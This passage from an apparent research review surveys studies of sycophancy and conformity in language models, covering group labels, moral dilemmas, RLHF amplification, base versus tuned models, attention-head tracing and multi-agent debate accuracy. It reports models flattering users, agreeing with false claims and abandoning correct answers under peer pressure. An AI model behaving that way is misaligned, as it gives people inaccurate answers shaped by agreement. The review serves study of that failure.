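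Human majorities were the exception, as models followed them about as often as unlabelled peers (11.8% against 13.3%, a difference that could be chance). Soffer and colleagues suggest that training models to take human input seriously may cancel the usual reduction in following. A simpler explanation they offer is that models already assume unlabelled study participants are human, in which case the label "human participant" would add no information.

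### When a correct ally makes things worse

Soffer and colleagues then had one of the seven peers give the correct answer. In one example, a student proposes that a plant's growth will be proportional to the hours of light it gets, and the question is what kind of statement this is. Six AI assistants answer that it is a theory, and one human participant correctly answers that it is a hypothesis.

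One might expect this to help the model keep its right answer. But on average across the three kinds of label, a correct ally from the other group made models *more* likely to adopt an own-group majority's wrong answer:

| Wrong majority | No ally | Correct ally from the model's own group | Correct ally from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| Other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

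A likely explanation is that the ally ties each answer to one group. When all seven peers are blue, the prompt contains no green answer. Once a green peer gives the right answer, the right answer comes from green and the wrong one from blue. A model that discounts the other group's answer will then discount the correct one, even though it had reached that answer by itself.

The results fit this account fairly well. Models discounted the other group most with colours, less with model families and least with humans, and an ally from the other group did harm in the same order (6.1, 5.2 and 2.5 points). The same mechanism would explain why an ally from the model's own group helped against a majority from the other group. When the ally and the majority shared a group, the labels didn't line up with the answers, and the ally made no detectable difference. An unlabelled ally made no detectable difference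 on average either.

This is awkward for mixed groups. A developer might add another company's model to a team because it makes different mistakes, but its corrections would then be labelled as an outsider's.

### What step-by-step reasoning removes

All these models had to answer with a single letter. When Soffer and colleagues let them explain their reasoning first, conformity to unlabelled peers fell from 13.3% to 6.7%. The label effects shrank too. Conformity was 8.1% with an own-group majority and 5.6% with an other-group majority, and neither differs reliably from 6.7%. An other-group ally no longer did harm (conformity was 8.0% with the ally and 8.1% without). An own-group ally still helped against an other-group majority, lowering conformity from 5.6% to 3.9%.

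In Soffer and colleagues' direct comparison, models that reasoned still followed own-group majorities more than other-group majorities, by 2.4 points (p = 0.001). Their description of reasoning as neutralising the preference for one's own group is therefore a little too strong. The preference remained when the labels were colours or families, but there was no reliable gap for AI and human labels.

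The peers were always wrong when they agreed, so the experiment measures Resistance but not Receptivity. It can't show whether reasoning also makes models refuse good corrections, as it did on two of Hussain and Nielbo's benchmarks, or whether an own-group label makes models more likely to accept them.

### Could a label be a clue to reliability?

It makes sense for an agent to consider who gave an answer if some peers know more than others. The models may simply treat the labels as hints about whose answers are better.

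This explanation doesn't fit model families well. Models from one family tend to share mistakes, so their agreement should be weaker evidence for a model in that family than for one outside it. The outsiders here were labelled GPT models, which gives little reason to think them incompetent. A model looking for reliable, independent evidence should therefore have followed the GPT majority at least as readily as a majority from its own family, but it followed the GPT majority less than half as often. The colour labels carry no information about reliability, though a model could wrongly treat them as if they did.

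A further experiment tests the objection more directly. Soffer and colleagues replaced the group labels with safety credentials, describing peers as "safety-aligned" or "safety-audited", or as lacking that status. They varied separately what the model was told about its own status. These are the conformity rates, averaged over the two credentials:

| What the model is told about itself | Wrong majority with the credential | Wrong majority without it |
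|---|---|---|
| It has the credential | 23.5% | 2.9% |
| Nothing | 19.6% | 6.2% |
| It lacks the credential | 18.9% | 11.8% |

The objection is partly right, because the middle row shows that labels can work as clues to reliability. The model had no group of its own there, but it still followed credentialed peers three times as often. A safety audit has little to do with knowing biology, but it does count as a recommendation.

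The peers' credentials alone can't explain the differences within a column, where those credentials stay the same. Models gave up 2.9% of their correct answers to follow peers without the credential when they had it themselves, and 11.8% when they lacked it too. Some of this gap could arise because a model told that it is unaligned or unaudited has a reason to rely less on its own answers. But a model told that it has the credential should, if anything, rely on its own answers more. It followed credentialed peers more often than a model told nothing (23.5% against 19.6%), as we would expect if models favor their own group.

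The evidence is weaker for models that lack the credential and face peers who have it. These models should have followed those peers less than models told nothing did. They did so with "aligned" peers (14.9% against 19.2%), but they followed "audited" peers slightly more. Credentials seem to matter more than membership when the two conflict. In the worst case in the whole experiment, a credentialed model gave up 35.8% of its correct answers when it faced a credentialed wrong majority and the one correct peer lacked the credential.

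### What this implies about motive

Models followed the blue majority almost four times as often as the green one, although both majorities gave the same wrong letter to the same questions. The content of the answer can't have caused that difference, and neither can repetition, because both prompts contain the wrong letter seven times.

That conclusion covers only the difference between the groups. Models also gave up 13.3% of their correct answers without labels, and we can't tell from the colours how much of that came from weighing evidence, repeating text or being agreeable.

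Soffer and colleagues argue that a wish to please explains the label effects poorly, because it gives a model no reason to agree less with a green majority than with an unlabelled one. A model trained to please people should also follow human peers most closely, but these models followed AI peers more. Soffer and colleagues instead point to the training text, which contains many examples of people trusting insiders and doubting outsiders. The model would then be continuing a familiar pattern in the text, without any stake in its side winning. This would be a subtler form of text continuation than copying the last answer in a list.

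The prompt itself may contribute, because assigning a model to Group Blue for no stated purpose suggests that the group matters, and a model good at following instructions may act accordingly. This could also explain why Gong and colleagues found no effect when they relabelled a teammate's message as tool output, since their labels described the message's source without assigning the model to a group.

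A human peer is also different from the user, whom the model is trained to serve. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) asked eight models to respond on a seven-point scale to 78 moral dilemmas, such as whether one may break a promise to prevent serious harm. They then told each model that a position it hadn't chosen was its own previous answer, the user's, or another AI's, and recorded how often the model came to favour that position over its original one.

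GPT-4o did so 91% of the time when the position was supposedly its own, 44% when it was the user's and 17% when it was another AI's. For the newer GPT-5.4, the figures were 13%, 11% and 8%. In seven of the eight models, the rate was higher for the user's supposed view than for another AI's, sometimes by very little. So models do seem to give the user's view some extra weight, even if they don't do the same for an anonymous human participant's. No model favoured the user's view over one attributed to itself, which is hard to explain as flattery. Much of the effect of self-attribution depended on the word "your".

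### One ally on a moral question

Wang and Koch also tested seven of these models in groups of four agents, all copies of the same model. One agent gave its view of a dilemma, the other three argued from assigned positions, and the first agent answered again. The number of peers opposing the first agent ranged from zero to three. Wang and Koch measured how much the probability that the agent gave to its first position changed.

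GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-3.7-Max all held their position on average when two peers opposed them and one supported them. When all three peers opposed them, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and Qwen-3.7-Max gave way on average, but GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 still held. Two smaller models, Phi-4 and Qwen-2.5 7B, lost confidence roughly steadily with each extra opponent. Against three opponents, the five stronger models ended with less than half their probability on their first position in 41.5% of trials, compared with 91.5% for the two weaker ones.

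A single ally therefore seems to matter a good deal here. But the agent has a vote too, so one ally against two opponents makes the split even. In Soffer and colleagues' experiment, the agent and its one ally still faced six opposing peers.

GPT-4o, GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen-3.7-Max even became more confident with one ally and two opponents than with three supporters. Wang and Koch read this as heightened resistance under pressure. Qwen-3.7-Max's gain of 0.31 in the group experiment is puzzling, because in their first experiment it put almost all its probability on its chosen position before anyone tried to persuade it, which would leave no room for such a gain. Presumably the two experiments measure the starting point differently.

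The stronger models are also mostly newer, and two weaker models are too few for a reliable comparison. Because the dilemmas have no correct answers, the results can't show whether keeping an answer was better than changing it.

### How many peers, how able and how wordy

*Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) examines other features of the peers, using questions that have correct answers and agents without group labels. One agent makes the final decision after reading an answer and a short reason from each of five peers. The researchers instruct some of the peers to argue for a particular wrong answer.

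The number of peers on each side mattered most once the wrong peers were in the majority. The table shows accuracy on questions about race and ethnicity from BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. These questions don't give enough context to determine the answer, so the correct response is that it is unknown.

| Peers arguing for the wrong answer | GPT-4o | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.0% | 99.0% |
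| 2 | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| 3 | 88.2% | 66.8% |
| 4 | 47.4% | 54.7% |
| 5 | 23.7% | 27.8% |

o4-mini is a reasoning model from 2025, trained to work through a problem before answering, and it did no better than GPT-4o until four peers were wrong. This is a much less encouraging result than Soffer and colleagues' halving. The instructions may be partly responsible. Ko and colleagues told the deciding agent to answer "based on the responses generated by other agents", and some prompts asked it to synthesise everyone's input. An agent that goes with four out of five peers is arguably doing what it was told.

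More capable peers were more persuasive. With three wrong peers, Qwen2.5 7B scored 29.9% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options, when the peers were copies of itself, and 22.6% when they were the larger Qwen2.5 14B. The score was 25.2% when the peers were GPT-4o, even though it is a stronger model still. Ko and colleagues suggest that arguments persuade better when they come from the same model family. If so, models may favour peers from their own family even without a label, perhaps because of a similar style. The evidence is mixed. On BBQ, Gemma 3 12B lost far more accuracy to copies of itself than to GPT-4o, but Qwen2.5 7B lost slightly more to GPT-4o than to Qwen2.5 14B.

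Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy fell by about 10 points on BBQ questions whose context states the answer when a single wrong peer argued in three paragraphs instead of one sentence. Longer arguments also contain more claims, so length may not be the only cause. The same model lost accuracy across MMLU-Pro when three wrong peers presented themselves as credible experts or presented their arguments as logical and backed by evidence. Neither style made Qwen2.5 7B easier to mislead.

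## Whether helpfulness training makes agents give way

Helpfulness training is the usual explanation for why agents give way to their peers, but base models, which haven't had this training, follow their peers too. There is decent evidence that people prefer agreeable responses and that training can amplify this preference. It is much less clear that this is why agents follow each other.

### How training could teach agreement

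Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed existing comparisons between pairs of responses and found that people were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's views. Developers use such comparisons to train a reward model, which scores responses by how much people would like them. Both people and reward models sometimes rated a convincingly written sycophantic response above a correct one, and optimising responses for a high score sometimes made them less truthful. All five assistants in the study were sycophantic, but they date from 2023 or earlier.

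Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out mathematically how training on such a preference changes a model. For example, suppose a user makes a false claim, and the base model agrees with it 30% of the time and corrects it 70% of the time. Suppose also that raters pick the agreeing response in 60% of comparisons.

In the most common kind of reward model, the odds that one response is preferred to another equal e raised to the difference between their scores. If the agreeing response is preferred 60 to 40, the odds are 1.5, so it scores about 0.41 higher.

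Reinforcement learning then pushes the model towards higher scores, with a penalty for moving away from the base model. The best trade-off between the two has an exact form:

new probability of a response = base probability × e^(β × score) ÷ Z

Here β is larger when the penalty is weaker, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the example, training with β = 1 multiplies the odds of agreeing by 1.5, and the model now agrees 39% of the time. Training with β = 5 multiplies the odds by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, and the model agrees 76% of the time, so a mild preference among raters has become a strong tendency in the model.

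Whether training raises or lowers agreement depends on which responses the raters prefer. If they had picked the correction in 60% of comparisons, the same training (β = 5) would have cut agreement from 30% to about 5%. The size of the change also depends on the base model, because the formula can only multiply its existing tendency to agree. Under the original preferences, a base model that agreed 1% of the time would reach 7%.

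Real responses don't fall into two groups with one score each, so Shapira and colleagues state the condition more generally. Agreement increases if the average value of e^(β × score) is higher for the base model's agreeing responses than for its other responses. For small β, this happens when agreeing responses score higher on average. For large β, a few agreeing responses with extremely high scores can increase agreement even if agreeing responses score lower on average. In their experiments, such gaps in reward were common and changed the models' behaviour in every configuration.

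This is a good argument about users, but it explains convergence between agents only if the habit of agreeing carries over from users to peers, and if raters tend to prefer agreement on the kind of question that agents work on. Raters may well prefer a correction on an exam question with a known answer.

### Base models give way too

In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) tested whether the explanation applies to peers by comparing the base and instruction-tuned versions of four small models from 2024 on 400 humanities questions from MMLU. For each version, they kept only the questions where it assigned the right answer a probability above 80% when working alone, so lucky guesses should be rare.

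Three other models had each written two or three persuasive sentences in favour of the same wrong answer. The prompt showed the question and these arguments, followed by a line such as "All three models agree the answer is B". The tested model then had to complete the words "The correct answer is (" with a letter. These are the conformity rates, counting only questions that the version knew:

| Model | Named peers, base | Named peers, tuned | Unnamed peers, base | Unnamed peers, tuned |
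|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.9% | 75.75% | 90.6% | 81.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 58.2% | 87.2% | 73.5% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.5% | 15.2% | 50.0% | 24.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.8% | 8.3% | 7.6% | 10.7% |

The base versions could answer fewer of the 400 questions correctly (189 to 315, against 359 to 400 for the tuned versions), so the columns don't compare exactly the same questions. Kumarappan and Mujoo therefore repeated the comparison on questions that both versions of a model could answer correctly, and included a third condition. Base models gave way at least as often as tuned ones in 10 of the 12 comparisons. The channel through which the peers' text reaches a model also matters. In the third condition, which used a different channel, tuning cut the rate at which Qwen gave way from 92.0% to 37.9%.

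An agent evidently doesn't need helpfulness training to give way. Base Llama had none and still gave up about three quarters of the answers it was confident of.

Both exceptions involve Mistral. Tuning made it give way much more when its peers were named, and less when they were unnamed. The tuned version might have been favouring its own family, since one of the named peers was a Mistral model. But the peers also included Gemma and Qwen models, and the tuned versions of those two gave way slightly less when the peers had names.

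Kumarappan and Mujoo based these rates on the models' internal states rather than on the letters the models produced. They counted a model as having given way if its state at a late layer was closer to the typical state for the wrong answer than to the typical state for the right one. In tuned Llama, at least, the output agrees with this measure, since the probability of the correct letter fell by 0.76 on average when the named peers argued against it.

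### Arguments, agreement and one dissenter

The line saying that everyone agrees turned out to matter more than the peers' names. Kumarappan and Mujoo varied the line and the quality of the arguments separately, using tuned Llama and unnamed peers:

| Peers' arguments | Without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberately nonsensical | 10.25% | 45.5% |
| Persuasive | 35.75% | 81.0% |

The line added 35 to 45 points, although the model could have got the same information by reading the three arguments. Better arguments added 25 to 36 points, so this model responded to the quality of the reasoning, unlike some of the models in Gong and colleagues' tests.

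Some of the effect looks like text continuation. The sentence "The correct answer is B", which mentions no peers or source, changed the answer on 64% of questions. It nearly repeats the words that the model then has to complete. "Three models agree the answer is B", also given without arguments, changed the answer on only 30.25%. If deference were the main cause, the sentence citing three models should have changed more answers than the one citing nobody.

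Copying doesn't fully explain the results either. When the prompt contained three arguments and a closing line claiming that "3 out of 3 sources" agreed, the rate was 82.25%. Changing this to "100 out of 100" reduced the rate to 64.75%, even though both lines contain the same wrong letter. Kumarappan and Mujoo suggest that a claim works better when it fits the rest of the prompt.

When one of the three named peers argued for the right answer, the rate at which tuned Llama gave way fell from 75.75% to 5.25%. Across channels, the drop was between 54 and 73 percentage points. The dissenter also made the line about agreement untrue, but that can't explain the whole drop, because unanimous arguments without that line still produced a rate of 35.75%.

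The dissenter hardly needed to argue, since the rate fell to 13.25% when it just said "I disagree with the other models" and named the right answer. One dissenter also helped in a group of six. The model changed its answer on 78% of questions when all six opposed it, but on 20% when one of the six dissented.

This is a far bigger benefit than other tests found. A dissenter reduced conformity on MMLU by about a third across the 23 models Hussain and Nielbo tested, and an unlabelled ally made no detectable difference in Soffer and colleagues' experiment. The peers in those tests gave answers without arguing for them, and the models were not told that their peers all agreed. Much of the pressure here came from apparent unanimity, so a dissenter could reduce it more. There is little reason to expect a 70-point improvement in an ordinary group of agents.

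### Where the peers' answer takes over

If base and tuned models give way for the same reason, they should do it in the same way internally. A language model processes text in a series of layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B), each adding to an internal state it keeps for every word. Activation patching is a method for finding the layer at which something changes.

The researchers run the model twice, once on the question alone and once with the peers' arguments added. During the second run, they replace the internal state at one layer, at the position just before the answer, with the state from the first run, then let the remaining layers run normally. If the answer is still wrong, the peers' influence must enter at a later layer. If the answer is now correct, the later layers don't reintroduce that influence.

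In tuned Llama, overwriting the state at layers 10 to 12 made no difference. Overwriting it at layer 14 raised the probability of the right answer by 0.29, and at layer 16 by 0.67. From layer 18 on, it restored about 96% of what the peers' arguments had removed. The peers' influence therefore appears mostly between layers 14 and 18. Tuned Mistral showed the same pattern at almost the same layers.

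Kumarappan and Mujoo also separately patched the two main parts of each layer: attention, which moves information between positions in the text, and the multilayer perceptron, which works on each position alone. Only patching attention made a difference, which is not very surprising because attention is the only way for the peers' words to reach the position where the model answers.

Patching also links the dissenter's effect to these layers. Replacing the state with one from a run that included a dissenter worked 73% as well as replacing it with one from a run with no peers.

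Kumarappan and Mujoo also tested whether peers' arguments work mainly by strengthening or weakening patterns in the model's internal state. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits that state into thousands of separate patterns. On 50 questions, resetting the patterns that had weakened under the peers' arguments lowered the probability of the wrong answer by 15.6 points, while resetting those that had strengthened lowered it by only 2.3. They conclude that pressure mainly suppresses the model's ordinary reasoning and doesn't activate a special circuit for sycophancy. But resetting the weakened patterns raised the probability of the *right* answer by just 1.8 points, so suppression can be only part of the explanation.

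Layers 14 to 18 may be where a model selects its answer whether or not anyone is pressing it, rather than where it gives in. If it normally selects its answer around layer 17, then pasting in a state from a later layer of the undisturbed run mostly supplies the finished answer.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, used a control to separate the effect of a user's suggestion from the normal selection of an answer. They patched the same tuned Llama after a user had suggested a wrong answer ("I believe the answer is (B)"), and again with no suggestion but with the letters of two options swapped. The swap should change the letter the model gives, because the same answer now has a different letter. Patching began to restore the original letter at layer 17 after a swap, and at around layer 12 after a user's suggestion. So the suggestion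 reaches the answer position several layers before the model selects an answer, and the end of Kumarappan and Mujoo's range probably reflects the normal selection of an answer.

### The same parts before and after tuning

Chen and colleagues then examined the attention heads, the units that work in parallel within each attention layer. Tuned Llama has 1,024 of them. A small group in the earlier layers carried the user's suggestion, and a different group in the later layers retrieved the answer. The patching used only questions on which the model had given in to the suggestion, so the share of wrong answers started at 100%. Overwriting the output of four early heads reduced it to 13.5%.

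These early heads don't simply copy words from the prompt. None of the ten strongest met the standard criteria for copying heads, and eight of them were also among the strongest when the user described the wrong answer without using any of its words, for example by calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element". This model must therefore be doing more than continuing the text by repeating a letter.

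Seven of the ten strongest early heads and nine of the ten strongest late ones were the same in the base and tuned versions of Llama. The late heads had almost identical average effects before and after tuning (0.117 and 0.118). But the tuned model's ten strongest early heads had more than twice as much effect in that model as in the base model (0.116 against 0.051).

Chen and colleagues take this to mean that training amplified the parts of the model that carry a stated opinion without changing how it retrieves answers. That would fit Shapira and colleagues' account, in which training multiplies an existing tendency, but it seems to conflict with the finding that base and tuned Llama gave way equally often to named peers.

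The two results can both be right because they measure different things. Chen and colleagues measured the share of the shift towards the wrong answer that a head accounts for, so the doubling doesn't show that the model gives way more. Picking the heads that are strongest in the tuned model also exaggerates the difference a little. Across all the early heads, the increase was closer to a third.

A different kind of comparison suggests that instruction tuning can protect a model from becoming more sycophantic. Consistency training teaches a model to give similar outputs to related inputs, mostly by training it on its own responses. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) first made models sycophantic on purpose by training them on conversations in which a user got an arithmetic problem right and the model confirmed it. The models then tended to confirm wrong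 answers as well. Consistency training increased this tendency by 19.8 percentage points in base Llama models and changed it by −0.2 points in the instruction-tuned ones.

Africa and Mani call this strong protection from RLHF. It shows that tuned models are harder to push further into an artificial habit of agreeing with users, not peers. It doesn't show that they are less inclined to agree in the first place. Still, it is some evidence against the simple view that helpfulness training makes models agree.

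### Being influenced and being unsure

A model may rarely change its answer because it ignores its peers' answers or because it has high confidence in its own. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) separate these two explanations using 13 versions of small open models, including base models, versions from later training stages and released models.

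They measure firmness as the log-probability of the model's answer minus that of the suggested answer, when nobody has suggested anything. The push is how much the suggestion reduces this difference. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the firmness.

For example, suppose one model assigns a probability of 82% to the right answer and 10% to a particular wrong answer. The right answer's lead is ln(82 ÷ 10), or about 2.1. A second model assigns them 98% and 1%, a lead of about 4.6. A suggestion that reduces both leads by 3 changes the first model's answer but not the second's, although it influenced both models equally.

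Both of these models would have passed Kumarappan and Mujoo's 80% filter. Post-trained models are typically more certain of their answers than their base versions, so we can't tell from the conformity rate alone whether Gemma's fall from 56.5% to 15.2% means that tuning made it less open to its peers or only more certain.

Yao and colleagues found that a claim in the prompt alongside the question influenced every base model. Base models gave more weight to a professor than to someone who is usually wrong, and they ranked sources in the same order as their tuned versions did. Later training changed how much each source counted and made the models harder to sway. This is consistent with Kumarappan and Mujoo's view that the tendency to follow others' answers comes from learning to predict text. A base model could learn this deference from its training text without being rewarded for it, much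 as Soffer and colleagues suggest for the group labels.

The results were very different when a user objected to an answer the model had already given. After "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their answers. Every tuned version dropped its answer more often than its base model, at every level of initial certainty. When the objection named another answer, most tuned models dropped their more certain answers about as often as their less certain ones. Yao and colleagues interpret this as compliance, because a model treating the objection as evidence should drop its more certain answers less often.

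Base models may keep their answers only because those answers are already in the text and are easy to repeat. That doesn't explain why tuned models change theirs, since their earlier answers are in the text too.

Chen and colleagues found a matching difference inside tuned Llama. The model's response to doubt without an alternative answer ("Are you sure?") relied on largely different attention heads from its response to a stated opinion. Only four of the ten strongest heads were the same, and several of the new heads involved in responding to doubt seemed to work by suppressing the model's original answer.

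This distinction may explain part of a long disagreement over whether base models are sycophantic. Yao and colleagues cite 2022 work by Ethan Perez and others in which large base models already agreed with users' opinions, and RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. A 2023 test of OpenAI's base models found little or no such agreement. More recent studies differ on whether sycophancy comes from pretraining, instruction tuning or training on people's preferences, and they often test the models in different settings.

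In a live debate, unlike in Kumarappan and Mujoo's tests, an agent has usually committed to an answer before its peers reply. Helpfulness training could therefore matter more in debates than those tests suggest. But it may affect how agents respond to each other less than how they respond to users, since the objections in Yao and colleagues' tests came from a user, and most of the models in Wang and Koch's experiment gave a user's view more weight than another AI's.

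### What training can still explain

All the models in Kumarappan and Mujoo's comparison have 7 to 9 billion parameters and date from 2024. Today's leading models are far larger and have had much more reinforcement learning, often to make them reason before they answer. Their developers rarely publish the base versions, so outsiders usually can't repeat the comparison on these models. The 2024 base models may also have picked up some assistant habits, because their web training text probably included some chatbot conversations.

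Another weakness is that the experiment forced the model to answer with a letter. When Kumarappan and Mujoo removed the words "The correct answer is (", four wrong peers moved tuned Llama on 68% of questions, down from 80.25%. But the measurement without those words was unstable. When they set it up with 2,000 questions instead of 400, it counted the model as giving way 49.25% of the time when all the peers were wrong and 38.5% of the time when all of them were right. It provides very little evidence about agents that write out their answers freely.

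Choosing a letter is also a narrow kind of agreement. An agent that accepts a date of birth from a peer may be doing something quite different from one that praises a colleague's plan. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) compared three proposed forms of sycophancy across 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier given only the text of the responses identified the form just 57.8% of the time, but the three were perfectly separable in the models' internal states from layer 14 onwards. Evidence that base models give way on facts therefore can't establish whether helpfulness training makes a team compromise with its own expert, or makes agents in a long-running group welcome each other's plans.

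Training is still a plausible cause of some of the differences between models. The four families already differed before tuning, from 4.8% in base Qwen to 75.9% in base Llama with named peers, and helpfulness training can't have caused that. But tuning lowered Gemma's rate by about 41 percentage points and raised Mistral's by 29. All four tuned models had been through some form of helpfulness training, so the details must matter, such as which responses the raters preferred, how hard the developers optimised for them, and whether the training included cases where the right response was to disagree. We therefore can't tell from a developer's use of RLHF alone whether a tuned model will give way more or less than its base model.

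## What happens to correct answers when agents debate

In a live debate, unlike in experiments with scripted peers, every agent can change its answer. An agent with the right answer may give it up, or the others may adopt it. The value of a debate depends on which happens more often and on how the group turns its members' final answers into one.

### The method and the hope behind it

Yilun Du and colleagues described the standard form of multi-agent debate in the 2023 paper *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. In each round before the final vote, each agent receives a prompt containing the other agents' reasoning "as additional advice" and a request for an updated answer.

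Researchers hoped that debating agents would accept a sound argument even if they couldn't have produced it themselves. Du and colleagues tested groups of copies of one model and reported that debate improved results in mathematics and on factual questions.

A debate can beat a single agent even if the messages don't help, because the agents also vote, and a vote cancels out mistakes that only one of them makes. The fair comparison is between a vote after the debate and a vote on the answers the agents give before they communicate.

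### Groups with a weaker member

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* makes this comparison for groups of three agents, drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker Mistral-7B. The groups debated for two rounds on questions from MMLU, CommonsenseQA (everyday questions with five options) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). The figures below show the accuracy of the group's vote before and after the debate, averaged over five samples of 100 questions.

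| Group | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Mistral | 74.6% → 72.4% | 82.8% → 80.8% | 93.4% → 93.0% |
| Three Llama | 63.0% → 58.6% | 61.6% → 57.8% | 87.6% → 84.2% |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2% → 50.2% | 51.8% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 75.8% |
| One GPT-4o-mini, two Llama | 66.2% → 64.4% | 65.0% → 68.0% | 88.4% → 92.8% |
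| One of each | 66.6% → 65.4% | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |

Accuracy fell in 21 of 30 cases (ten groups on three benchmarks). It fell for all ten groups on CommonsenseQA but for only four on GSM8K. Many of the changes are small enough to be due to chance.

Replacing one of three Llamas with Mistral roughly doubled the group's loss from debating, from about 4 points to about 8. Mistral had much less effect on a pair of GPT-4o-minis. Adding one GPT-4o-mini to a pair of Llamas improved their results on two of the three benchmarks, so differences in ability can help as well as hurt. In 2024, Andrew Estornell and Yang Liu argued on theoretical grounds that more varied groups should debate better, but only some of the results from these mixed groups support that.

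When agents changed their answers, they went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. Debate therefore made the average agent less accurate, but wrong answers were not necessarily more attractive, because a group that starts mostly right has more right answers to lose. Suppose agents begin with 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones. If they abandon 10% of the right answers and correct 30% of the wrong ones, they lose 8 right answers and gain 6, so accuracy falls even though each wrong answer was three times as likely to change as each right one.

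Agents were most likely to abandon a right answer when nobody else in the group shared it, and they were less likely to keep a right answer in the second round than in the first. In one version, the prompt told each agent that it would receive a payoff for every correct answer and should maximise its total. Agents given this prompt lost right answers about as often as those without it, and in many cases more often. This suggests that they didn't agree only because they took agreement to be the goal, since the prompt clearly stated the real one.

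### Peacemakers and troublemakers

*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) studies how disagreements end when at least one agent is right. It defines the disagreement collapse rate as the share of these disagreements that don't end with every agent giving the right answer.

The rate also counts debates that end with the agents still divided, although its name suggests only agents giving in too soon. Two agents who never changed their answers would score 100%, the same as two agents who always settled on the wrong answer. So a high rate shows that the debate failed to spread the right answer, but not why.

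With two agents, drawn from Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, the rate was 55–63% on MMLU-Pro and 80–86% on CommonsenseQA. With three agents, it fell to 27–37% on MMLU-Pro and 43–52% on CommonsenseQA. A third agent usually gives one side a majority, which makes a lasting split less likely.

Adding a judge to the two-agent debates brought the rate down to between 36% and 46%. The judge was another copy of Qwen3-32B that had to pick one agent's answer. Choosing at random between one right answer and one wrong one would have given a rate of 50%, so much of this improvement comes from requiring the judge to pick an answer.

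Yao and colleagues found that three copies of Qwen3-32B scored 72.1% on MMLU-Pro after debating, compared with 66.5% for one copy. They didn't compare the debate score with a vote on the three copies' first answers, so exchanging messages may have contributed little to the gain.

To test whether sycophancy caused the failures, the researchers had GPT-5-mini read the debates and rate how much each agent merely echoed the others. On CommonsenseQA, the ratings correlated at 0.90 with how often agents abandoned correct answers. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rating instructions listed changing an answer to match the others, without independent reasoning, as a sign of sycophancy. An agent was therefore likely to get a high rating because it had switched.

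A second experiment is more informative because it changed the agents' behaviour directly. Yao and colleagues wrote eight versions of the system prompt, ranging from a "troublemaker", who reasons independently and is willing to disagree, to a "peacemaker", who puts harmony above accuracy, and tested every combination in two-agent debates. Pairs of agreeable agents generally did worst. The best pairs leaned towards independence but often included one fairly agreeable agent, and they recommend mixing independent and agreeable agents.

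The evidence for mixing personas is weak. Across 45 persona combinations for two copies of Qwen on CommonsenseQA, accuracy ranged only from 82.0% to 83.9%, and the same pair scored 83.6% without personas. When Qwen debated Llama, accuracy ranged from 79.0% to 82.1% over 81 combinations, compared with 81.0% without personas, and the best pair consisted of two troublemakers. The best of 81 results will also be high partly by luck. The gap between best and worst was larger on MMLU-Pro, reaching 5.9 points for Qwen and Llama. Prompting both agents to be agreeable is clearly a bad idea, but it's less clear that agreeableness lowers accuracy much in an ordinary debate.

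### Ten agents with and without peers

Agents also change their answers when they get another try without debating. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) therefore compared debates with groups whose members revised alone. Each group had ten copies of one model (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B or Ministral-3-8B), which answered in three rounds. In a debate, each agent saw its own last answer and those of the nine others, with shortened versions of their reasoning. In one control, each agent saw only its own last answer. In another, it saw reasoning about unrelated problems. All the groups then voted, including those whose members revised alone.

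The questions came from GSM-Hard, which puts large and unusual numbers into school mathematics problems, and from five difficult MMLU subjects. The table shows the accuracy of individual agents and of the group's vote after the third round.

| Model and benchmark | Average agent, debating | Average agent, alone | Vote, debating | Vote, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GSM-Hard | 56.1% | 54.0% | 58.8% | 61.0% |
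| Llama, GSM-Hard | 36.9% | 32.2% | 39.3% | 41.0% |
| Ministral, GSM-Hard | 14.4% | 37.3% | 20.7% | 48.3% |
| Qwen, hard MMLU | 59.9% | 62.2% | 60.7% | 66.7% |
| Llama, hard MMLU | 43.8% | 42.4% | 45.0% | 47.7% |
| Ministral, hard MMLU | 59.0% | 63.5% | 62.0% | 65.3% |

The vote was less accurate after a debate in all six cases, though the drops in the two Llama cases could be due to chance. Debating also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), mostly because every agent had to read what nine others wrote.

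In three cases, the average agent was right more often after debating than after revising alone, but the vote was right less often. Voting helps most when agents make different mistakes. On GSM-Hard, it added 7.0 points for the Qwen agents that had worked alone but only 2.7 for those that had debated, because the debaters' mistakes had become more alike.

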